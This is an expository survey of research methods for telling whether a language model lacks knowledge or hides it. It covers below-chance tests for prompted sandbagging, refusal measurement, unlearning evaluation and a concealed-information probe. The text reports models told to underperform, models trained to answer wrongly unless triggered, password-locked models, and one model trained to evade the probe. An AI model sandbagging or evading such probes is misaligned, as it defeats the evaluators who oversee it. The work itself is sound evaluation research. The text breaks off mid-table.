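A chance-level score is weak evidence of ignorance, partly because developers can train a model to spread its probability evenly across the options. But if a model reliably scores below chance, that is evidence that it knows the answers. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory loss. On questions with two options, a patient who remembers nothing should get about half right, so one who gets far fewer right must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

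The same reasoning applies to a model, including one that has to choose an option after abstaining. A model that guesses on 120 four-option questions will get 10 or fewer right only about three times in a million. But low scores can have other causes. If A is rarely correct, a model that always chooses A will score below chance. Randomizing the order of the options prevents this. A model can also score below chance if it believes popular misconceptions that appear as options in most of the questions. In that case it should score just as badly when told to do its best.

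*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models told to do badly would reveal their knowledge in this way. Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3.5 mini each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four types of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. One instruction was to "deliberately underperform". Cacioli compared the accuracy for each of the 12 combinations of model and subject with the 10% expected from guessing.

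None of the 12 fell below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answer as under ordinary instructions on 61–89% of the questions. Llama complied, but it favoured two positions, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. The normalised entropy of its letter counts fell from 0.977 to 0.793. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

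When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of their eight combinations of model and subject, with a low of 2.4%. So they could avoid right answers, but did not do so when told only to underperform.

Avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than finding it. Under ordinary instructions Qwen scored 33.8% in physics, which gives k = 0.26. If it had avoided only the right answers it knew and guessed on the other questions, it would have scored about 7%, but it scored 3%. The difference is only a few questions, but it makes sense because a model can tell that an option is not the least plausible of ten without knowing that it is right. A below-chance score therefore shows that a model has information about the answers, but not that it could identify the right ones.

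Llama's preference for E and F could have come from the test's fixed option order. Cacioli checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. When told to underperform, Llama chose E on 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, so its overall preference did not follow the content of the options.

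The preference for certain letters was much weaker on individual questions. After the options were rotated, Llama chose the same letter on 37.3% of the questions and the same content on 19.7%. Cacioli had required the same letter on more than 50% of questions before concluding that the model was choosing by position. Two independent draws from such uneven letter counts would match about 31% of the time, so 37.3% is only slightly higher than chance.

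Llama's knowledge still affected its choices. It chose E on 72.1% of the questions where E was right, but on only about 47% of the others, assuming the right answers were spread evenly over the letters. When the right answer was at A, its accuracy was 4.3%, which is below chance. However, a model that seldom chooses A would score just as low without knowing any of the answers, so an experimenter should apply the below-chance test to all positions together.

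A habit of choosing one letter can also hide knowledge almost completely. In the study with the null prompts, Cacioli told Llama 3 8B to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. It chose I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, which would count as no knowledge after the correction for guessing. Under ordinary instructions it scored 38.4% on the same questions, for a k of about 0.32. The normalised entropy of its letter counts was 0.006, a clear sign that the score did not measure its knowledge. A larger model might follow the instruction properly, and its letter counts could then look normal while its score fell below chance.

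## Does a refusal show that the knowledge is missing?

A model that declines to say where Tobias Wendlake was born may still have the answer stored. It may have stored the county but not the town, it may be following a policy against discussing individuals, or it may have declined because the prompt made declining easy. An experimenter has to establish that the reply is a refusal before weighing these explanations.

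### Recognising a refusal

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "unknown". This misses refusals in unexpected wording and also flags some answers, such as "The exact day is unknown, but she died in 1900", which gives a year. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that both decline and answer, as when a model says it can't answer but then guesses. The search would count that reply as a refusal and discard the guess.

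Another method, used by the commit-abstain margin, measures the probability of the tokens that open an abstention. It requires no generated text, but it ignores everything after the opening. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives the example of a reply that offers help with writing and then declines to write fake reviews. In that paper, a judging model quotes the words where the refusal starts. Under its instructions, stating that there is no evidence does not count as declining. In a test for absent knowledge, this rule would miss "There is no record of Wendlake's birthplace".

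A judging model can instead decide whether the whole reply contains an answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to judge replies to questions about when and where people were born or died. Their instructions count "Possibly York or Bath" as an answer because it offers two candidates. A reply that says "IDK" and then lists York, Bath and Paris to explain the disagreement among sources counts as no answer, though a search for place names could not distinguish it from the first reply.

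The judge agreed with human labels on all 40 replies in a first sample and on 19 of 20 harder ones, which Ellinger and Groh chose for their refusal-like wording or borderline uncertainty. Both samples are small. A judge that was wrong on 7% of replies would still match all 40 labels in the first sample about one time in twenty. The judge also received only replies from which the software had failed to extract a usable date or place. If a model wrote "I can't be sure, but perhaps 1893", the software could extract the year and score the reply as an ordinary answer, without recording the doubt.

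### A coarser answer instead of none

In their main experiment, Ellinger and Groh trained models to give a less precise answer when unsure of the details. For each question about a person's birth or death, they drew 20 samples at temperature 1 and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. Suppose nine samples give Ludlow, eight Shrewsbury and three Hereford. No town reaches 16, but 17 samples imply Shropshire, so the model would learn to answer "Shropshire". If no value had the support of 16 samples, the model learned to answer "I don't know".

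Their scoring gives 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong one, and between 0 and 1 for a right one, depending on how much it narrows the possibilities. An exact date scores 1, a year about 0.54 and a decade 0.36. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give the exact date only if the date has more than a 77% chance of being right.

Before training, Ministral 3 3B got 38% of the dates right. Cutting its answers to the year would have raised this to 75%, so many of its wrong dates contained the right year. Training raised its average score on dates from −0.24 to 0.30, while cutting its answers to the year would have raised it to 0.15. Training raised the larger Gemma 4 31B's score less, from −0.03 to 0.16, while cutting its answers to the year would have raised it to 0.30.

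After training, all four models tested gave less specific answers more often when the original model had been less confident. But training on agreement among samples also preserves repeated hallucinations. All 20 of Gemma's samples implied that the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, and the trained model gave that year, but he was born in 1893. On kinds of question outside the training set, the original Gemma's answer was judged better than the trained model's in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the original had abstained and the trained model gave a wrong answer.

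An experimenter can look for partial knowledge without training anything. If a model declines to name Wendlake's town, the experimenter can ask for his county and country.

### Ignorance or policy?

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories under two headings: things a model cannot do and things it should not do. They found that no set of categories could keep every refusal in one place. A text-only model asked for a graphic image, for example, has both kinds of reason to refuse.

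The reason a model gives for refusing is some evidence of why it refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), annotators label the main reason in each refusal, ignoring phrases such as "As an AI", which don't explain the refusal by themselves. However, a model can state a reason that had no effect on its behaviour, so it is better to change the possible causes and see whether the refusals change.

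This requires varying the sensitivity and difficulty of the questions separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. The table shows illustrative refusal rates for three models. The first refuses 60% of questions about obscure facts, the second refuses 50% of sensitive questions, and the third does both independently.

| Question | Abstains when ignorant | Refuses by policy | Does both |
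|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obscure fact, harmless | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Well-known fact, sensitive | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Obscure fact, sensitive | 60% | 50% | 80% |

A test of only obscure, sensitive questions could hardly distinguish the first two models. The harmless questions show how refusals depend on difficulty, and the well-known facts show how they depend on sensitivity. The same comparison could help when developers have trained a model to refuse questions about facts they want it to forget.

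Matching the difficulty is tricky because a model's accuracy on sensitive questions is hard to measure when it refuses them. The experimenter could match facts by how often they appear on the web, or by the accuracy of a similar model without safety training. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the question and image the same and changing only the instruction. One version tells the model to refuse if the image lacks the necessary evidence, and another tells it to refuse only harmful requests. All the questions are harmless, so a safety refusal under the second instruction shows that the model is applying the policy to questions it should not cover.

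*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal inside six models. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, for instance, one prompt might name a fictional target and another a real but sensitive one. Each of these two prompts had a matching control that the model should answer.

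The researchers measured how a model's activations shifted between each refused prompt and its control. In the layer where the shifts for policy refusals and knowledge refusals were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. A probe trained to separate policy refusals from their controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on policy refusals, where chance was 50%. Signals specific to each kind of refusal became pronounced only in the last layers.

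A probe that detects policy refusals may therefore also respond to abstentions and fail to identify why a model refused. Separating the two could be even harder in practice, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Their knowledge questions were also about fictional or otherwise unsupported things, not real facts that a model lacked.

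### The Refusal Index

Even when every refusal is an abstention, the refusal rate doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions. Telling a model to be more cautious can raise the rate without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this ability with the Refusal Index, which is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong.

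A Spearman correlation ranks the questions by the model's probability of refusing and by its probability of being wrong, then correlates the two rankings. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a question that it is more likely to get wrong, 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if it tends to refuse questions it could answer. The formal definition counts a refusal as an error, which would create some correlation automatically. The estimation method avoids this by using the errors the model makes when it has to answer.

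Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs instead:

1. The model goes through all the questions and may refuse any of them.
2. It goes through the refused questions again, with a prompt that forbids refusing.

The runs give four counts: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. The method then assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the thresholds, and the value of ρ that best fits the four counts gives the index:

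Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 of the 1,000 wrong if it answered them all. With both rates at 50%, ρ = sin(2π(q − 0.25)), where q is the share of questions that the model both refuses and would get wrong. If it would get 350 of the refused questions wrong, q is 0.35, ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57. With 300 such questions the index is 0.30, and with 250 it is 0, the value expected if the model refused at random. The refusal rate is 50% in every case. Even with an index of 0.57, the model would have answered 150 of the 500 refused questions correctly.

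Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA, and the models' scores on the index ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. The table shows seven of these models. Newer versions have since replaced most of the seven.

| Model | Refused | Right among answered | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
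| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 71% | 14% | 0.34 (0.29 to 0.39) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 17% | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 19% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |

Qwen3 32B and GLM-4.5-Air refused equally often, but Qwen's refusals tracked its errors much more closely. GPT-4.1 mini refused five times as often as GPT-4.1 but had almost the same index. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models.

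To check that the index does not simply follow the refusal rate, the researchers gave five models four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The standard deviation of the refusal rate across prompts averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. The index also agreed well with a more compute-intensive measure based on 100 samples per question.

Pan and colleagues report the index for five models on four other datasets. It averaged 0.48 on questions generated from Wikipedia and 0.56 on questions with a passage supporting a false claim, but only 0.24 when the passages contradicted each other and 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer. Questions in the last two datasets have no right answer, so the researchers mixed them with equal numbers of the Wikipedia questions. The low values suggest that the models often answered when the passage gave them no good basis to.

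The index has weaknesses too. Its rankings of models agreed only moderately across eight test settings, with a score of 0.47, where random rankings would score 0.25 and identical ones 1. If a model refuses again in the second run, the method counts the refusal as a wrong answer, which raises the index. One of the 16 estimates also looks unreliable, because Gemma 3 12B's reported index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19. Pan and colleagues caution that the index may not suit safety refusals. If a model refused questions about well-known facts because they were sensitive, its index would fall even if it recognised its own ignorance perfectly.

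### Declining questions the model can answer

In the second run, a correct forced answer counts as a sign that the model should not have refused. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tests this idea on true-or-false logic problems that supply all the necessary premises, so it tests reasoning rather than recall. With "Unknown" as an option, three models declined an average of 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers removed the option and asked again, accuracy on the declined problems ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and datasets. Corrected for guessing between two options (twice the accuracy minus 1), this means the models knew between about 5% and 67% of those answers.

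The lowest figure belongs to GPT-5.4-nano on a set of synthetic puzzles. The paper presents this as the clearest case of unjustified abstention, because the model declined 69.4% of the puzzles but answered 61.9% correctly when it could not decline. However, the puzzles were true-or-false questions, and guessing alone would get about 50% right, so an accuracy of 61.9% means that the model knew only about 24% of the answers. Declining 69% of the puzzles looks reasonable for a model that could not solve 76% of them.

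There is better evidence that the question format affects how often models decline to answer. When researchers added "Unknown" to four-option questions, models declined at most 7.4% of them, even on a logic test where their accuracy without that option was only 51–73%. They also replaced "Unknown" with the random word "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One model explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The paper concludes that an extra option triggers abstention whatever its wording, but the models could easily work out what "Cerulean" stood for, because the prompt still asked whether each statement was true, false or undetermined (or "uncertain" in one dataset).

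The models also gave incorrect reasons for declining. When asked whether a problem was too hard for them or unanswerable, they chose "unanswerable" in 94.6–100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's explanation for refusing.

The retest may overstate what the models knew when they declined. Its prompt told them to pay more attention and said that the problem could be solved, which gave them new information as well as a second attempt. Models that answered "False" when unsure would also score above 50% if most of the declined statements were false. The full datasets contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but the declined statements may not be evenly split. A partner company hosted the models, and, according to the paper, they performed very differently from the public versions.

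A more basic objection is that forced answers may draw on partial knowledge that the model was right not to assert. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every declined problem would score 66% when forced. Correcting for guessing would then give a figure of 32% for the answers it knows, though it isn't sure of any of them. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, the model should decline, because answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 75%. The paper argues that forced accuracy would be close to 50% if the problems were simply too hard. This doesn't answer the objection, because partial knowledge would also raise accuracy above 50%.

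Sampling each problem ten times could help separate the two explanations. A model that knows 32% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would get about 32% of the problems right all ten times. A model with an independent 66% chance of being right on each attempt would do so on only 1.6%.

Forced answers are easier to interpret when the question is open-ended, because a random guess at a clockmaker's birthplace is rarely right. SimpleQA's questions are open-ended, so the finding that about nine in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were wrong is clearer evidence about its abstentions than a true-or-false retest would be.

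## How can knowledge that is gone be told from knowledge that is hidden?

Unlearning is a useful test case because the experimenter knows in advance which facts should be missing. Suppose a model knows that Tobias Wendlake was born in Ludlow, and a developer changes the model to behave as if it had never read about him. Researchers call the training data about him the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

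If the changed model stops answering "Ludlow", the fact may be gone, or the model may be refusing to give an answer it still has. It may also have learned to name another town, or the training may have damaged it so badly that it fails most questions of any kind. A test that only counts correct answers about Wendlake gives a low score in all four cases.

### How unlearning produces refusals and inventions

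Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, reverses training to make the answer being forgotten less probable. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often produces invented answers or gibberish. Lowering the score of an answer such as "Ludlow" moves probability to other tokens, but nothing in the training controls which ones. Methods that make a model refuse avoid this problem but leave the knowledge in place, so another prompt may still bring it out.

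*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes on questions about hazardous biology. A method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten material towards a random direction, greatly lowered multiple-choice accuracy. But the model refused only 1.4% of open questions, and it made up a description of the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" refused many of the open questions but could still pick the right multiple-choice answers.

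Yang and colleagues propose detecting stored knowledge with an energy index, −T ln Σ exp(z/T), where z is a token's score, T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They take low energy to mean that the model has a confident answer. However, adding the same amount to every score lowers the energy without changing any probability. At T = 1, four tokens that all score 0 have an energy of −1.39, and four that all score 5 have an energy of −6.39, but each token has a probability of 1/4 in both cases. Any link between energy and knowledge is therefore empirical, and energy becomes weaker evidence of knowledge once developers train a model to have high energy on forgotten questions, as Yang and colleagues do.

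### The retrained model as a reference

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. The retrained model shows how a model behaves when it has not seen that data.

That behavior may not look like ignorance. If a web page outside the forget set gives Wendlake's birthplace, the retrained model may answer "Ludlow", and a properly unlearned model should too. If no other source gives it, the retrained model may invent a town. Yoon and colleagues accept both results because they define unlearning as removing the influence of particular data, which doesn't guarantee that the model will decline to answer or answer correctly. A developer who wants the model never to name the town also needs a refusal policy.

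Many tests leave out the comparison with a model retrained without the data. TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, includes a retrained model, but several later studies used TOFU without it. MUSE uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks but not to interpret its memorisation scores. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, have no retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues regard them as tests of suppression. They recognise that retraining a large model is often too expensive. They would accept a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, as long as researchers state what the substitute can and cannot show.

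Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, show that the target score for unlearning can be far above zero. They trained image-and-text models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then tried to make them forget 100. On one benchmark, the original model answered 99% of the questions to be forgotten correctly, while a model trained only on the other 900 answered 81%, presumably by using the images and its general knowledge. Successful unlearning would therefore lower the score by only 18 points.

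Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 scored below 70% on questions they should still have been able to answer. These models averaged only 30–42% on the forget set, depending on the setting, so a ranking by lowest forget-set accuracy would have favoured the damaged models. Among the other 170, 78% had scores closer to the retrained model's than the original model did, but the internal activity of 94% had moved farther from the retrained model's. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also reports that a model's outputs can suggest it has forgotten information that is still recoverable from its internal representations.

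Khan and colleagues also reordered the options on science questions that models seemed to have forgotten. Unlearned models then answered 25% correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained model. These percentages apparently cover only questions that a model had missed in the original order, since the retrained model answered 82% of the whole forget set correctly. Some of the forgetting evidently depended on the order of the options.

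### Checking against facts nobody taught the model

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a similar problem with wording. They taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained matching models on only the second set. On the phrasings used in training, some unlearned models closely matched the models never taught the first set. On new phrasings, however, those unlearned models still gave the forgotten facts a probability about 17 times as high as that of facts they had never learned, a difference of 2.82 nats.

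The retrained model is also a noisy reference. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the results for individual facts differed by at most 0.93 nats in 90% of cases, so a smaller gap between an unlearned model and a single retrained one could be due to chance.

They also developed a check that doesn't need a retrained model. It compares how much the probabilities of the forgotten facts have changed since before training with the same change for similar invented facts that nobody taught the model. If the probabilities of the forgotten facts have risen significantly more, the model still has some of the information. An experimenter could compare Wendlake with a made-up clockmaker in the same way.

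This check correctly flagged the original model in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and it passed the retrained model in 44. It needs enough untaught facts to reach statistical significance. With four facts of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is too large to be significant after correcting for the 16 to 20 unlearned models being compared. Raising the number of untaught facts to 16 lowers it to 1/4,845, which is small enough.

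Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% could be shown to have as little knowledge of the forgotten facts as of the untaught ones, within the 0.93-nat margin. Yang and Yeung also subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers, which hides knowledge without removing it. In 12 of the 45 combinations, the resulting model passed every test based on its outputs.

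### Training a model to find every option equally likely

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of question to distinguish removing a fact from obfuscating it, or hiding it behind false ones. An open question asks where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, a yes/no question asks whether he was born in a particular place, and a multiple-choice question asks which of several places is right. A model that has learned to answer "Berlin" to the open question may still identify Rantzau as the correct answer when asked the other two.

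The researchers' own method trains a model to give equal probability to every option on multiple-choice questions about the person. They use a language model to generate 300 to 400 of these questions per person, and the method doesn't need the right answers. A second part of the training preserves the model's original probabilities on questions about other people, so that it doesn't learn to give equal probabilities on every subject.

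The table compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about the people the model should forget. The obfuscated version was trained on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. The multiple-choice questions have five options, so chance accuracy is 20% and the maximum entropy is 1.61 nats.

| Version | Open questions refused | "Yes" to true answers | "Yes" to false answers | Multiple choice correct | Entropy (nats) |
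|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% | 30–48% | 74% | 0.18 |
| Obfuscated | 9% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 1.10 |
| Trained on flat choices | 93% | 78% | 58–66% | 19% | 1.61 |

The refusal rate of 92.72% is the most striking result because the training contained no examples of refusals. The training only made the answer options equally probable, yet the model then replied to open questions that it could find no information on a person named Wilhelm Wattenbach. The training may have weakened the internal signal that a name is familiar, which normally suppresses a chatbot's default tendency to decline. This explanation is speculative because Sun and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity.

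After each round of training, the researchers asked the model for a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. The experiment therefore shows that flat-choice training can produce refusals, but not how often it would do so without this adjustment. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, refused 88% of the questions but needed more trainable parameters to do so.

The maximum entropy is weak evidence of removal because the method trains for it directly. The yes-or-no questions are a more independent test, and on these the model still output "yes" for true answers 12 to 20 percentage points more often than for false ones. This difference may be a trace of the original knowledge, but it could also be chance, because the test included only 23 true answers.

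A model that had never read about Wattenbach probably wouldn't give every answer the same probability either. His name suggests a German birthplace, so the model should prefer Rantzau to Geneva. Sun and colleagues define unlearning as matching the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact, but they don't test such a model. Yoon and colleagues classify methods that train for high entropy as obfuscation, the same label Sun and colleagues use for the methods they reject.

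### Honest ignorance

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, aim for what they call honest ignorance, where a model no longer has the knowledge and its replies state this. In a forced choice, the forgotten answer should have no advantage, but it should not always rank last, because an attacker could then find it by picking the least likely option. The model should abstain when asked about forgotten facts and keep answering other questions.

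The method trains a model using a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives a prompt stating that it has no information about the person, and the model learns to match the copy's token probabilities on replies that the model writes. The method blocks the tokens that would spell out the forgotten answer, so that the model doesn't relearn it from the copy. A second part of the training lowers the probability of the answer alone, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". A third part preserves answers about other people.

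The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text, on 120 four-option questions about fictional people with portraits. They compared their method with two ways of making the original model refuse without changing its parameters. One was an instruction to say "I don't know", and the other was steering, which adds a pattern associated with refusal to the model's internal activity. In the table, the margin is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one, averaged over the questions.

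| Version | Correct when free to refuse | Exact "I don't know" | Correct under forced choice | Mean margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67% | 0% | 64.17% | +1.30 |
| Told to refuse | 0% | 100% | 43.33% | −0.24 |
| Steered to refuse | 0% | 92.5% | 45.83% | +0.16 |
| Honest-ignorance training | 5% | 70% | 15.83% | −3.69 |

The steered model never gave a right answer when it could refuse, but it picked the right option 45.83% of the time when forced to choose. Forced choice therefore reveals hidden knowledge but understates how much there is. Steering changed no parameters, so the model still stored everything the original did. Yet after correction for guessing, its score suggests knowledge of 28% of the answers, compared with 52% for the original. Interference from refusal can thus partly explain a low forced-choice score.

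After honest-ignorance training, the right answer ranked first on 15.83% of the questions, second on 30%, third on 30% and fourth on 24.17%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the preference for the right answer has dispersed, leaving nothing an attacker could exploit. But with 120 questions, the standard error around the 25% expected by chance is about 4 percentage points, so 15.83% is 2.3 standard errors below chance. A model that guessed uniformly would score that low only about 1% of the time. A below-chance score like this could mean that the model recognises the right answer and avoids it.

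However, the paper's own chi-square test on all four ranks gives p = 0.09, so the overall pattern is compatible with an even split. Always choosing the option at the most successful rank would be right 30% of the time, which is unremarkable for the best of four such rules. An attacker who discarded the top option and guessed among the other three would be right 28% of the time. These tests show that the avoidance, if real, would be of little use to an attacker, but they don't show that no information remains.

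The most useful check rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. Accuracy rose to 27.71%, slightly above chance, so the low score probably came largely from the original order of the options. But a test with 120 questions can't rule out that the model retains the answers to about a tenth of them.

The model is not guessing uniformly on individual questions, either. A mean margin of −3.69 nats means that the top wrong option is typically about 40 times as probable as the right one. Chen and colleagues report a normalised entropy of 0.979, but that measures how evenly the right answer's rank is spread across questions, not how evenly the model spreads probability over the options in each question.

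Other results cast more doubt on the claim that the knowledge is gone. On a set with reworded questions and altered images, the trained model was right 40% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model. Rewording alone had left its accuracy at 4%, so the altered images probably explain the higher accuracy. Training the model only to refuse left forced-choice accuracy at 50%, and training it only to suppress the answers left it at 58%. The large drop appeared only when the researchers combined the two kinds of training, so it is hard to attribute the drop to erasure rather than to an interaction with refusal.

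The 25% target may also be wrong, because a model that had never seen the profiles might guess some answers from the portraits. Chen and colleagues tested no such model. Khan and colleagues excluded the same benchmark from their main study because training had barely taught their model the profiles, which left little knowledge for an unlearning method to remove. Their model answered 18.9% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 6.2% for a retrained model.

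### Does the refusal survive a second question?

If a model responds that it doesn't know something, a mild follow-up shouldn't change its answer. After each refusal, Gu and colleagues asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as stable if the model answered yes or refused again.

A model that had gone through RMU and then learned to say "I don't know" refused 63.4% of the biology questions in the first round, but only 26.2% in both rounds. A proposed alternative trains the model so that its internal activity on forgotten material resembles the activity that accompanies its refusals. With this method applied after RMU, the model refused 60.9% in the first round and 45.4% in both. With it applied after a variant of RMU, the figures were 64.3% and 63.0%.

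An unstable refusal does not prove that the model has the answer, because the experimenter never asks for it in the follow-up. "I'm not sure" and "No", which could mean "No, I don't know", both count as changes of position. A model might also change its reply simply because the user seems doubtful. A better test would be to ask for the answer again and check whether the model gets it right more often than a retrained model does.

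Gu and colleagues also tested whether models chose "I don't know" for its meaning by replacing that option with a sentence about the weather in California. Models unlearned by gradient ascent chose the weather sentence about as often as they had chosen "I don't know", as long as it was the last option. When the position varied, they chose each about 20% of the time, which is chance for five options, so they had been choosing "I don't know" because it came last.

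### A concealed information test for models

Questions and answers cannot always distinguish a model that hides a fact from one that lacks it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic method that looks for recognition instead. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner presents a suspect with a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and checks for a stronger physical response to the true one. Dingeto's version measures a language model's internal activity:

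1. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, record its activity at the last token of each option.
2. Subtract the average for the decoys from the value for the right option, and average this difference over the questions to get a "recognition direction".
3. On a new question, score each option by how strongly its activity points in that direction. The highest-scoring option is the one the model recognises.

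If a model answers Hereford but its activity points to Ludlow, the knowledge may be hidden. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction in the activity. Adding this direction to the activity for a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The table shows how often the test identified the right option for models that were hiding answers or had gone through unlearning. Chance is 25%. The last column gives the result on questions the models did not know.

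| Condition | Right option identified | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer wrongly (eight models) | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Trained to answer wrongly unless given a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Locked with a password by other researchers | 93% | About 30% |
| Before unlearning with RMU | 85% | 35% |
| After unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |

Recognition stayed high when models hid answers, but after unlearning it fell almost to the level of unknown questions. The drop was less complete in another model, where recognition fell from 91% to 46% with RMU and to 51% with a different method.

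These figures overstate how well the test can judge a single wrong answer. Some option always scores highest, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A separate detector therefore measures how far the top option's score exceeds that of the option the model chose. It distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72 for the model Dingeto trained to hide answers, 0.89 for the password-locked model and 0.85 for another outside model. The detector also needs a copy of the model from before the change, which an outside auditor may not have.

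Dingeto acknowledges several other limits. The test requires a list of candidate answers, which the experimenter has to build from the model's own samples if none exists. A model can also learn to evade the test. One trained to do so brought recognition down to the level of unknown questions, yet still answered 71% correctly when given its trigger. The clean result for unlearning a single subject comes from one training run. The test also cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, since neither produces a signal.

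Low recognition after RMU is especially hard to interpret. RMU disrupts internal activity on the forgotten material, so it could destroy the signal that the recognition test measures while leaving the fact recoverable from the parameters. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues suggest using this as a test, by fine-tuning both the unlearned model and a retrained one on harmless material and checking which forgotten facts return. If "Ludlow" returns only in the unlearned model, the fact was probably hidden.

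## Can an invention be told from a correct but unusual answer?

Varied samples, an unfamiliar name and answers that differ from other models' are signs of an invention, but correct answers can show them too. Samples can vary because the question has many right answers. A real person's name can be unfamiliar because the training text rarely mentions them. Other models can give a different answer because the right one contradicts most texts.

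### Questions with many right answers

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric if it comes from the question or from chance. More information reduces only the epistemic part. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with more than 50% confidence.

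Suppose a model spreads its probability over Ludlow, Hereford, Shrewsbury and Leominster when asked where Tobias Wendlake was born. This uncertainty is epistemic, because checking the parish register would remove it. If the model is instead asked to name any place near the Welsh border, the same spread has the same entropy but is harmless, since all four answers are right.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this impairs detectors. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. A result of 0 means the score did no better than discarding at random, and 1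 means it ranked the answers perfectly. The table shows three of the scores.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with incomplete questions |
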